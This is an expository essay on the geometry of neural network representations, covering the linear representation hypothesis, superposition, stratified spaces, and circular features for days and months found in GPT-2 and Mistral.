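# Curved and stratified structure in the learned representations of neural networks

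## Representation spaces and the shapes they can have

A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or an image, into long lists of numbers, called representations or activations, and computes its output from them. A list of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space, so one list from each of a thousand inputs gives a cloud of a thousand points. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, examine the shape of these clouds to find out what a network has learned and how it stores it. Much of this work assumes that each concept is a direction in the space and that a representation is a sum of a few such directions. But a growing number of analyses report circles, spirals, surfaces, and places where the local number of dimensions appears to change.

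### From tokens to representations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, numbers or punctuation marks. For every token in its vocabulary it stores one fixed vector, the token embedding, and these vectors make up the rows of a large table. Reading a token therefore begins with a lookup. After that comes a series of additions, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives, minus a few technical steps, as

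h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the representation of one token after layer l, and h(0) is its embedding. The term a(l) comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from other positions in the text. The term f(l) comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by one more matrix and converts the result into a probability for each possible next token.

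The token "bank" starts from the same row of the embedding table in "the river bank" and "the savings bank". By the end of the first layer, its vectors in the two phrases differ because attention has added something different to each.

All the vectors in this chain have the same number of components, so the embeddings and the later representations can be mistaken for points in one space. This makes it easy to treat a finding about one as if it applied to the other.

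### Three clouds of points

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, studied only the table of token embeddings. For GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the table holds 50,257 points in 768 dimensions. These points are fixed after training and don't change with the prompt, so "bank" has a single point for all its meanings. The word "embedding" can be confusing because, as Robinson and colleagues point out, many software packages offer an "embedding" of a whole sequence, and that vector comes from a later stage of the computation.

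Representations of running text form a different point cloud, one with no fixed size, because the model can always be given more text. Its shape depends on the layer and on the choice of texts. Li and Sarwate (2025), in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, took 500 samples from each of six collections of film reviews, product reviews, tweets and news, and recorded the output of the last hidden layer. Clusters in such a cloud may result from the model or from the decision to mix tweets with news.

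Researchers can also study averages of representations. For days of the week, a researcher can collect many sentences that mention Monday, average their representations at one layer, and repeat this for the other six days. The averaging removes most of what varies between sentences and leaves seven points. Seven points span at most six dimensions regardless of the network, and they are too few to measure a local dimension, so any curve drawn through them is partly the researcher's addition. An average may also fall where the network never produces a representation. For example, if the representations of the Monday sentences were spread evenly around a ring, their average would be in the empty middle.

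A result about one cloud is weak evidence about the others without an argument connecting them. Robinson and colleagues needed a separate theorem, which holds only under certain conditions, to argue that irregularities in the token table can carry through to a model's output. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) say in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim about a straight direction is well defined only for a stated model, location in the network, feature and dataset. Claims about curves should specify the same things.

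### Directions, manifolds and two kinds of dimension

A direction is a vector of length one. The dot product of a representation with that vector is how far the representation lies along the direction. All the weighted sums of one or more directions form a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin.

A manifold is a space that looks like flat space of one fixed dimension near every point. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional manifold because a small enough patch of it looks like a piece of a plane. The tangent space at a point is the flat space that best fits the manifold there. Curvature measures how quickly a path that stays on the manifold has to turn.

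Suppose a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. The local dimension is 1, because from any point on the circle there is only one independent way to move, forwards or backwards through the week. The linear dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that holds the data or nearly all of their variance. Here it is 2, because the circle fits in a plane but not on a straight line. The seven points vary equally along the plane's two axes, so no single direction accounts for more than half of the variance.

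Two opposite points on the circle are 2R apart in a straight line, but the shortest path between them along the circle, called a geodesic, has length πR. The straight line passes through the centre, which does not represent any day.

The gap between local and linear dimension can be much wider than this. As the angle θ goes from 0 to 2π, the point (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ) traces a closed loop with local dimension 1 and linear dimension 4. Each further frequency adds two to the linear dimension, so a concept with one degree of freedom can take up many linear dimensions.

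Mathematicians use the reach to measure how well behaved a manifold is, because curvature alone does not determine this. The reach is the largest distance from a manifold within which every point has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius R has reach R, because its centre is equally near to every point on the circle. Aamari, Kim and colleagues (2017) prove in *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* that if the reach is small, either the manifold bends sharply somewhere, with a radius of curvature equal to the reach, or two parts of it pass close to each other, with the reach equal to half the gap. For example, a long horseshoe whose ends almost touch has a small reach even if it bends gently everywhere.

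All of these definitions concern continuous shapes, but a cloud of data is a finite set of points, which has dimension 0. The dimension given for a cloud therefore describes a shape from which the points might come, over some range of distances. At very short range a point has no neighbours to count, and at long range nearly every other point is a neighbour, so the dimension has to be estimated at distances in between.

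### Spaces made of pieces

Some shapes are not manifolds but come apart into pieces that are. The standard definition, as Curry and Speranzon (2026), in *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic*, give it, describes a stratified space X by a nested sequence of closed subsets, called a filtration:

∅ = X₋₁ ⊆ X₀ ⊆ X₁ ⊆ … ⊆ Xₙ = X

Each difference Xᵢ \ Xᵢ₋₁ must be either empty or an i-dimensional manifold, and these differences are called the strata. X₀ consists of isolated points, X₁ adds curves, X₂ adds surfaces, and so on.

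A further rule, the frontier condition, controls how the pieces meet. In the version given in *Refinement invariance of intersection (co)homologies* (2019), if a stratum S touches the closure of another stratum S′ (S′ together with its edge), then S must lie wholly inside that closure and have a lower dimension than S′.

Curry and Speranzon use the example of a room with a winding corridor attached. X₀ consists of six points, the four corners of the room and the two ends of the corridor. X₁ adds the walls and the length of the corridor, and X₂ adds the floor. A person on the floor can move in two independent directions and a person in the corridor in one, so the local dimension falls from 2 to 1 at the doorway. The frontier condition requires the doorway to be its own stratum. If it belonged to the corridor, the corridor would touch the closure of the floor at one point while the rest of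 it lay outside, which the condition forbids.

A space can also fail to be a manifold without changing dimension. Three flat sheets joined along one line, like pages along the spine of a book, each have dimension 2, but together they do not form a manifold. Hotz, Huckemann and colleagues (2012), in *Sticky central limit theorems on open books*, call such "open books" the simplest singular stratified spaces. *Multiway Junction Conditions* (2024) gives a short proof that they are not manifolds. In flat space, a surface of one dimension less cuts a small ball into two parts, but the spine separates three pages. The points on the spine are singularities, which means that the space near them does not look like flat space of any single dimension.

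Someone who only estimated dimensions could miss the spine. The points within distance r of a point on the spine form three half-discs with a total area of 3πr²/2, compared with πr² around an ordinary point. Both areas grow with the square of r, so an estimate based on the rate of growth (the volume growth curve, which the stratified view relies on) gives 2 in both places. Curry and Speranzon had the same difficulty at the doorway of their room, where the estimated dimension was near 2.

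Singularities also change how ordinary statistics behave. Hotz and colleagues consider three rays joined at one point, with a data point on each ray at distance r from the join. The mean, defined as the point with the smallest sum of squared distances measured within the space, is the join. If one data point moves outwards to any distance up to 2r from the join, the mean stays at the join, whereas in flat space any such move would shift it.

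Mathematicians have not agreed on one definition of a stratified space; *Classification of Constructible Cosheaves* (2016) refers to a review of 14 definitions. Many definitions also require the surroundings to look alike all along a stratum, as they do along the spine of the book. In *Towards Stratification Learning through Homology Inference*, Bendich, Wang and Mukherjee (2010) state a common form of this requirement and note that it needs adjusting for a plane pierced by a line, since the line does not lie at the edge of anything larger. The requirement needs the same adjustment for the room's corridor.

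### Curved is one departure from flatness, stratified another

| Shape | Local dimension | Linear dimension | Reach | Singularities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | infinite | none |
| Circle of radius R | 1 | 2 | R | none |
| Two straight lines that cross | 1, except at the crossing | 2 | 0 | the crossing |
| Room with a corridor | 2 in the room, 1 in the corridor | 2 | 0 | the doorway; strictly, also the walls and the dead end |
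| Three flat sheets on one line | 2, except on the line | 3 | 0 | the line |

A space can be curved, stratified, both or neither, so evidence of curvature is not evidence of strata. For example, a circle bends everywhere but has no singularity, while two straight lines that cross have a singularity at the crossing but no bend.

In theory the reach separates the two cases. Martinez, Tang and Lin (2026) observe in *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* that a space has reach 0 wherever strata cross, even if each stratum alone has positive reach. (They count the two lines as two intersecting strata. The filtration above would divide them into the crossing point and four arms.) The cases are much harder to separate from data, because a reach of zero cannot be distinguished from a very small positive reach using a finite sample. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that their own test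 has this limitation. When it flags a token, the space around that token is either singular or very sharply curved, but the test cannot determine which.

### Methods that recur

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the straight axis along which a cloud of points varies most, then repeatedly adds the axis at right angles to the earlier ones that captures most of the remaining variance. The number of axes needed to reach a chosen share of the variance is a linear dimension, though papers do not always call it that. Li and Sarwate count the axes that capture 75% of the variance in each of their strata and call the result an intrinsic dimension, but this method would give 2 for a circle, which is intrinsically one-dimensional.

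A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the representation. If it succeeds, the representation contains that information in an easily readable form. The network may still not use the information, and Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates its presence with its use.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild each representation from a few directions, called atoms, chosen from a large learned set. After training, researchers infer what each atom stands for from the inputs that activate it. Each atom is a straight direction, so curves are a problem for the method.

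Steering means changing a representation during a run, most simply by adding a vector to it, and comparing the output with what the model would have produced without the change. This intervention can provide evidence about what the network uses, which PCA and probes alone cannot. But on the circle of days, adding a fixed vector moves every point in a straight line, generally off the circle.

### The manifold hypothesis and three views

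Work on high-dimensional data usually starts from the manifold hypothesis. Martinez and colleagues state it as the claim that data often lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold. Robinson and colleagues state a stricter version, in which the manifold has low curvature and no boundary. The stricter version is easier to refute, so a paper that rejects "the manifold hypothesis" may have rejected only the stricter version.

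Researchers hold three competing views of learned representations. The first is the linear representation hypothesis, under which concepts are directions and a representation is a weighted sum of a few of them. The second is that many concepts trace curves or surfaces, called concept manifolds, as their values change. The third, the stratified view, is that the space is made of manifold pieces joined together and its dimension varies from place to place. *Capsule Lens* (2026) lists directions for refusal and for space and time as evidence for the first view, and circles for days and months as evidence for the second.

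The views are more compatible than their slogans suggest. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) uses a subspace to locate a concept and then looks for a shape inside it, so finding a plane and finding a circle are successive steps. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), the language model Qwen places numbers on a curved manifold but uses only their positions along one straight direction to determine which of two is larger.

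## The view that concepts are directions

The linear representation hypothesis comes down to one equation. Give every concept i a direction vᵢ. The representation x of an input is then

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

with m concepts in all and nearly every coefficient aᵢ equal to zero. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" as an example. Its non-zero coefficients would include those for tennis, for each player, for England and for a decisive victory. Its coefficients for cats and algebraic geometry would be zero.

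The equation contains two claims. The first is that concepts add, so tennis contributes the same vector whether or not England also comes up. The second is that the coefficient measures intensity, so a text that is more about tennis lies further along the same direction. Chris Olah of Anthropic calls these properties "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling" in a note in *Circuits Updates* (2024).

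The way layers compute gives a reason to expect networks to store concepts as directions. A typical layer starts by multiplying its input by a matrix, which amounts to taking many dot products, so a neuron needs only one step to detect a concept stored as a direction. Elhage and colleagues made this argument in the 2022 paper that popularised the hypothesis.

### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 768 dimensions has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model surely needs more concepts than that. But the space holds far more directions that are nearly perpendicular. For example, if coin flips set each component of two d-dimensional vectors to +1/√d or −1/√d, both vectors have length one and their dot product is typically about 1/√d in size, which is 0.036 for d = 768.

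To read off concept i, take the dot product of x with vᵢ:

x · vᵢ = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over the other active concepts j

The sum is interference from those other concepts. Suppose at most k concepts are active, no coefficient exceeds 1 in absolute value, and no dot product between two different directions exceeds μ in absolute value. Then the interference stays below kμ. Researchers call this way of packing concepts superposition, and it depends on most coefficients being zero.

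Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough. In their construction, coin-flip directions work with probability at least 1 − δ when

d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

Suppose there are a million concepts, at most five of them are active, and the interference must stay below 0.5, which is enough to tell a coefficient of 0 from a coefficient of 1. Then μ is 0.1, and for a 99% chance of success the formula gives about 6,450 dimensions. A billion concepts would need only about 9,210, but allowing ten active concepts instead of five multiplies the number of dimensions needed by four.

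Garg and colleagues also show that reading concepts linearly takes more dimensions than storing them linearly. If any decoding algorithm is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough, but with dot products alone the number needed grows almost as fast as k². The vector used to read a concept also need not be the vector used to write it. The reading vector for "cat" only has to be nearly perpendicular to the writing vectors of the other concepts, and in one of their constructions a concept's own two vectors are almost perpendicular to each other. "The direction of a concept" can therefore mean either its reading vector or its writing vector. These results concern what a network could do, so experiments are needed to show what networks actually do.

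### How well the linear tools work

A linear probe takes the dot product of a representation with a learned vector and compares the result with a threshold. One of the best-known successes comes from Nanda and colleagues' study of a model that had learned to continue games of Othello. As Lee and colleagues recount, probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my piece" or "your piece" reached 99% in a middle layer. So a failed probe may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong concept. This flexibility is also a weakness of the view that concepts are directions, because a defender can keep redefining a concept until a linear probe for it works.

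In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Existing designs trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones. The best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. These probes pass each representation through a small non-linear network before scoring it, so their success shows that the information is easy to extract but leaves open whether it lies along a line.

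*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) is a cleaner test. In four model families, a linear probe trained on a base model to detect harmful requests kept similar accuracy on a reasoning model and a chat model derived from it, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35°. The cosine of 35° is 0.82, so the old probe would still pick up most of the signal. On an independent set of prompts, however, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, so the direction may partly track alarming vocabulary.

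Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) write in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that many probing studies lacked a causal check, which steering supplies. When Templeton and colleagues strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the model wrote more about the bridge. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues for curved representations but still describes linear models as "surprisingly powerful".

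The success is uneven, though. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a 28-layer model in which probing and steering for traits such as truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. The mathematical arguments that directions should form apply only to the last layer, so they do not cover the layers that provide the best evidence. Lee and colleagues also cite Merullo and colleagues, who found linear relations between items that often appear together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, but not between rarer pairs such as companies and their chief executives.

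Sparse autoencoders should give the most direct evidence because they search for directions without a preset list of concepts, but their results have long looked unstable. Two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point learn different atoms (the directions they use), and a broad atom in a small autoencoder often splits into narrower ones in a larger one. Peng and colleagues argue that true directions would still have detectable effects. They prove that if the sparse sum is exact and the inputs cover a rich enough range of concept combinations, any smaller set of directions must use at least twice as many at a time to reproduce the same representations. They compare this to a language whose only word for a tree means "tree beside a pavement". Describing a tree on its own then takes an additional word for "no pavement", so a separate word for "tree" makes the description shorter.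 An autoencoder with too few atoms should therefore recover the most common concepts first and keep them as it grows.

They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 atoms. About 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-atom autoencoders had a match in every larger one. Autoencoders trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their atoms, while the axes found by PCA had a median overlap of 1% and a maximum of 15%. The splitting also partly reversed. An atom for words beginning with "a" got worse as the autoencoder grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. This dip disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use as many atoms per text as the largest.

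This is the best recent evidence that the atoms reflect something stable in the representations rather than just the training run. However, a "match" only required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46°. That is very unlikely by chance in thousands of dimensions, but far from identical. The recovery theorem also assumes that the coefficients of the active concepts fill their whole range, which is not true of points on a circle because their two coordinates depend on each other. It is also unclear whether curved data produce persistent atoms too, which weakens the evidence that concepts are directions.

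### Whether a circle is linear

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles for days of the week, and many readers took this as a refutation of the hypothesis. The paper itself claims less. In a footnote, Engels and colleagues grant that the circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension. They keep the sparse sum and change what goes into it:

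x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + Vₘfₘ

Each fᵢ is now a short list of numbers instead of a single coefficient, and the matrix Vᵢ places it in a subspace nearly perpendicular to the others. Each fᵢ must also be irreducible, so that arbitrary bundles of concepts don't count as one. This means that no rotation or shift can split it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might. A circle is irreducible because fixing one coordinate of a point on it leaves at most two possible values for the other.

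Olah's note responded to this work. He writes that his team's 2022 definition had conflated two claims, that concepts are one-dimensional and that they add and scale, and that the second is more fundamental. If some concepts are multidimensional, most interpretability work can adapt with little change. In his picture, every point on the curve lies on a ray from the origin, and each ray behaves like an ordinary direction. A probe or steering vector for Tuesday uses the Tuesday ray, so the existing evidence from probes and steering vectors still applies.

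The reply is a good one and has testable consequences. If intensity is scaling, a change in meaning must change a representation's angle, and a change in strength must change its length (measured from the origin or from some fixed offset). A flat spiral around the origin would violate this, because two different values would lie on the same ray. If the strength of "Tuesday" varies from text to text, the representations should fill out a disc, which has local dimension 2, instead of a thin ring.

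Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims. The table shows how four of these claims apply to the seven days of the week, spaced evenly around a circle.

| Sense of "linear" | Claim | Seven days on a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | The same change of concept always adds the same vector | Can hold for Monday to Tuesday across sentences; fails for "the next day", since each step points a different way |
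| Linear readout | A dot product and a threshold recover the concept | Holds for each day; the angle itself is not a linear function of position |
| Sparse sum of single directions | Each concept has one direction and one coefficient | Fails if the day is one concept |
| Low-dimensional subspace | All values of the concept lie in a small flat subspace | Holds, with two dimensions |

The second row affects how to interpret the evidence from probes. If seven points are evenly spaced on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six. Linear probes for the seven days would therefore score perfectly on such a circle, so a perfect score doesn't show whether the days lie on a circle or have seven separate directions. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the general point that classes can be separable without having consistent directions that a researcher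 could use for manipulation.

Under some conditions, several senses coincide. The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* presents a proof that word offsets, linear probes and steering vectors all identify the same direction, given the usual way of turning scores into output probabilities and a measure of angle that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. But this result, too, is about the last layer. Elsewhere, researchers can switch senses without noticing. Yao and colleagues give the example of Arditi and colleagues, who estimated a vector for refusal (declining a request). In one experiment they added the vector at its original length, and in another they removed the part of the representation that lay along it, so its length no longer mattered. Both experiments worked and became evidence for a single "refusal direction", although they tested different claims.

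Curved features refute the version of the hypothesis that says every concept is a single direction, but not the version that says some concepts are, which Lee and colleagues complain is almost impossible to refute. Olah's wider version lies between these two, and it is informative only if the subspaces are low-dimensional and nearly perpendicular to one another. Any cloud of points lies in some flat subspace, so calling a loop linear would mean little if it needed hundreds of dimensions.

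### A sparse sum already has strata

A sparse sum of concept directions produces, without any curvature, both places where the local dimension changes and places where several sheets meet. Finding such places therefore doesn't rule out the view that concepts are directions.

Suppose four directions v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ are at right angles to one another. Their coefficients are zero or positive, as in the model of Peng and colleagues, and at most two are positive at once. When v₁ and v₂ are active, the possible representations a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ fill the quarter-plane between the rays along v₁ and v₂. Four directions make six pairs, so the whole set consists of six quarter-planes. Each ray is an edge of three quarter-planes, because its direction can pair with any of the other three. A tetrahedron has the same pattern, with six edges and three of them meeting at each corner.

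Near any point on a ray, the set therefore looks like three pages joined along a spine, which is not a manifold. It is a stratified space, with the filtration

- X₀ = the origin
- X₁ = the four rays
- X₂ = the six quarter-planes

The strata are the origin, the four rays without the origin, and the six quarter-planes without their edges. They satisfy the frontier condition because each ray lies entirely in the closure of each quarter-plane it touches, and the origin is the endpoint of every ray.

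The same thing happens with m directions, of which at most k are active. The largest pieces have dimension k, and m − k + 1 of them meet along each shared face. This is at least three whenever m is at least k + 2, and under the hypothesis m is vastly larger than k. The directions need not be at right angles. Peng and colleagues require that no combination of 2k or fewer directions cancels to zero. If a point could be written with two different sets of coefficients, each using at most k directions, subtracting one from the other would give such a cancellation. So the pieces meet only where they share active directions, even when there are more directions than dimensions.

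In the example with four directions, the rate at which volume grows gives a dimension of 2 everywhere, including on the rays. The local dimension varies when the number of active directions varies. If a fifth direction is added for a concept that only ever appears alone, the set gains a ray that touches the rest only at the origin, and the local dimension along that ray is 1. Similarly, if computer code activates two directions at a time and legal prose activates five at a time from a separate set, the local dimension is 2 in the region for code and 5 in the region for legal prose, although every concept is a straight direction.

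Strata alone therefore do not refute the view that concepts are directions. In a sparse sum, the strata must be flat and must all extend to the origin or a common offset, and scaling a representation away from that point must keep it on the same stratum. Curved strata, or two strata that meet only at a single point elsewhere, would be evidence against the view. Curvature is ambiguous evidence, however, if the model rescales its representations to a fixed length, because the six quarter-planes then become six circular arcs, still joined three at a time.

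## The view that concepts are curves and surfaces

On the second view, the points for many concepts form a curve or a surface, and position and distance on it carry meaning. A sparse sum can give a concept a subspace of several dimensions, but it doesn't determine where in that subspace the concept's points lie. If the days of the week lie on a loop, Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday and is closer to both than to Friday. Seven separate directions would leave out this order.

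Researchers had already found circles in small networks trained only on modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock), and a helix in the vectors that GPT-2 uses to mark positions in a text. But as far as Engels and colleagues knew, theirs were the first circles found in a language model that represented concepts in the text and affected the model's answers. Most later work on curved representations builds on this finding.

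### When a feature needs several dimensions

Finding a concept in a plane proves little unless the feature is irreducible. To make that condition exact, Engels and colleagues rotate and shift the feature's list of numbers, f, and cut it into two parts, a and b. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift makes the joint distribution of a and b take one of two forms:

- separable: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)
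- mixture: p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), with 0 < w < 1

In the separable form, a and b are independent. In the mixture, the δ(b) term means that b is exactly zero for a fraction w of the inputs, so those points lie on a flat piece of lower dimension. A Gaussian cloud of points is always separable, in any number of dimensions, because rotating it to its principal axes makes the coordinates independent.

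Real data never match either form exactly, so the test uses two indices that measure how close they come. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information, the amount that knowing a reveals about b, and the minimum is over rotations. For two-dimensional features, Engels and colleagues tried 1,000 angles. At each angle they sorted the points into a 40-by-40 grid and estimated the mutual information from the counts. A circle gives a high value at every angle.

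The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow straight band:

M(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

The maximum is over all directions v and offsets c. With ε = 0.1, the band extends on each side of its centre line by a tenth of the points' typical distance from that line. A high value suggests that many of the points belong to a one-dimensional feature.

Weekdays are an awkward case for this index. If the seven days are equally common and form tight clusters at the corners of a heptagon, a line through any two corners captures two-sevenths (29%) of the data. Taken strictly, the definition would even class seven exact points as a mixture. The case for calling the weekday circle irreducible is therefore stronger if the model also uses points on the circle between the days.

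### Finding circles without looking for them

Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, although each atom of an autoencoder is a single direction. They reasoned that an autoencoder could cover a circle's plane with two atoms, but it would then need both for nearly every point, and training penalises using many atoms at once. The autoencoder can use fewer at a time if it learns many atoms that point at different parts of the circle. Neighbouring atoms then have similar directions, so a group of similar atoms may indicate a multidimensional feature.

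They therefore began the search by grouping the atoms by cosine similarity. They rebuilt each representation from the atoms of one group only, which removed the other concepts. They then projected the rebuilt points onto pairs of principal axes, inspected the plots and computed the two indices.

In layer 7 of the smallest GPT-2, they sorted about 25,000 atoms into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half the groups by eye. One group showed the days of the week in order around a loop, another showed the months, and a third showed the years of the twentieth century. When they ranked all 1,000 groups by S × (1 − M), these three came 9th, 28th and 15th respectively. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, they examined about 2,000 of 2,700 groups and found the days and months again. The word "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between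 December and January.

Engels and colleagues found nothing else in Mistral that looked both interesting and clearly irreducible. They could not tell whether such features are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether their clustering missed them. This evidence alone gives little support to the claim that many concepts are curved.

The plots also supported part of Chris Olah's reply, in which a vector's angle gives its meaning and its length gives its strength. In GPT-2, the circles usually appeared on the second and third principal axes. The first axis tracked intensity, which showed up as the circle's radius, so Engels and colleagues describe the structure as a cone.

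### Moving a day around the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles by giving the models calendar problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Combining seven days with seven durations gave 49 weekday problems, and there were 144 month problems.

| Model | Weekday problems correct | Month problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
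| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Random guessing would get about 7 of the day questions and 12 of the month questions right, so GPT-2 could not do the task even though it had the circles. A model can therefore have a circle in its representations without being able to calculate with it.

To intervene on the other two models, the researchers took the representation of the day in every prompt at one layer and kept its first five principal components. They fitted a linear map from these to a unit circle, on which day number α has the coordinates (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). Then, in a prompt about Monday, they inserted the coordinates of another day, such as Friday, and set the rest of that token's representation to its average over all the prompts. They ran the remaining layers and compared the model's scores for the original answer and for the answer that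 would be right for Friday.

They made 294 such changes for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In early layers, the change had almost the same effect as copying in the entire representation from another prompt. It usually worked better than copying in the top five principal axes and leaving the rest unchanged. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the information about the day to the end of the prompt. The later layers needed only two numbers to determine which day the question was about, since the intervention had averaged away everything else at that token.

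The circle from the sparse autoencoder also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral it shifted the scores by an average of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the task. More negative numbers mean a larger shift towards the new answer. At layer 6, the autoencoder's circle gave −2.32, but the fitted circle had almost no effect (0.03). Engels and colleagues suggest that the unsupervised search may have found the more genuine feature.

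Engels and colleagues also inserted points off the circle, at radii from 0 to 2 and at 100 different angles. In layer 5 of Mistral, the answer depended on the angle, which divided the plane into wedges. This pattern fits both a circular code and seven separate rays. If later layers take a point's dot product with each of seven day vectors and pick the largest, moving the point further out scales all seven products equally and does not change which is largest. The wedges therefore do not show that the model uses the curve between the days. Engels and colleagues say it is unresolved whether any model uses its representations in a way that requires them to be non-linear.

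The best evidence that the points between days on the loop have meaning comes from phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral's 32, the early version of each day lay closer to the previous day and the late version closer to the next. This suggests that the loop represents continuous time, but the evidence comes from a plot rather than an intervention.

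Researchers have since traced the circles to the statistics of text, studied curved representations in a model that counts characters, and catalogued more shapes in Llama 3.1 8B. Others have asked what distance along such a curve means and how to choose between candidate shapes.

### What distance along the curve could mean

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, began by replotting the Mistral loops in three dimensions. The days and months still formed loops, but the loops also rose and fell along the third axis. The earlier flat circles were two-dimensional projections of these loops. A loop like this keeps the order of the week but needs more than two linear dimensions, so a theory that predicts only perfect circles would be too narrow.

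They define a feature, or concept, as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between every two of them. For dates, the values are the days of the year, and the distance is the number of days between them, going the shorter way round the year. A tree of categories can also be a metric space, and a concept that is only present or absent is a space with a single point.

Like Engels and colleagues, they use a sum of multidimensional features, but they split each feature's contribution into a strength and a unit vector that encodes the feature's value. In the ordinary linear hypothesis, that unit vector is fixed.

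The continuous correspondence hypothesis is that a continuous one-to-one map φ takes each value of the feature to its unit vector. If the set of values is closed and bounded, the inverse of φ is also continuous, so the concept and its representation have the same topology. A timeline becomes a curve that never crosses itself, and the cycle of dates becomes a closed loop. The map also preserves branching points, so the representation of a concept with branching values would not be a manifold.

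This hypothesis allows any amount of bending and stretching. Modell and colleagues suggest that bending could be useful because layers process representations largely through linear operations. If a model places the years of a century on a straight line, a dot product and a threshold can separate early years from late ones but cannot pick out the middle years. If the curve also has a coordinate proportional to the square of the year, one dot product can produce a value that peaks in the middle of the century. Their construction uses p + 2 dimensions to make every polynomial up to degree p readable with a single dot product, although the concept itself has only one dimension.

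A second hypothesis connects distance to cosine similarity. For any two values z and z′ that are close enough together,

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d(z, z′)²)

Here d is the distance in the concept, and g is some smooth function that starts at 1 and falls as the distance grows from zero. The exact form of g does not matter. The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2cos, and for small t, g(t) is about 1 + g′(0)t. Therefore

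|φ(z) − φ(z′)| ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d(z, z′)

A small step in the concept produces a step in the representation that is larger or smaller by the same factor everywhere on the curve. Adding up many small steps gives Modell and colleagues' theorem that the length of any path along the curve is √(−2g′(0)) times the length of the corresponding path through the concept. The shortest paths along the curve therefore correspond to the shortest paths through the concept.

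The theorem is about distances along the curve. Two points that are far apart along it can still have a high cosine similarity if the curve bends back on itself like a horseshoe. Cosine similarity can therefore be a poor guide to how closely two distant values are related, even when both hypotheses hold.

### Colours, dates and a stretched century

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on colours, dates and years. For colours and dates they used an OpenAI text-embedding model that outputs unit vectors of 3,072 numbers. For years they reused the GPT-2 representations that Engels and colleagues had extracted. They estimated distance along a curve by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest route through the links.

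The years from 1900 to 1999 fell along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Distances along the curve did not match the number of years between points, because recent years were spaced farther apart. The researchers therefore replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year OpenAI released GPT-2. The correlation between distances on this new scale and distances along the curve was 0.99. On the new scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

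The order of the years supports the correspondence hypothesis, but the 0.99 match in distances is weaker evidence than it appears. For any open curve, some rescaling of the years gives an exact fit, because each year can be relabelled with its position along the curve. The match therefore shows only that a simple formula is enough, and the researchers adopted that formula after the plain difference in years had failed.

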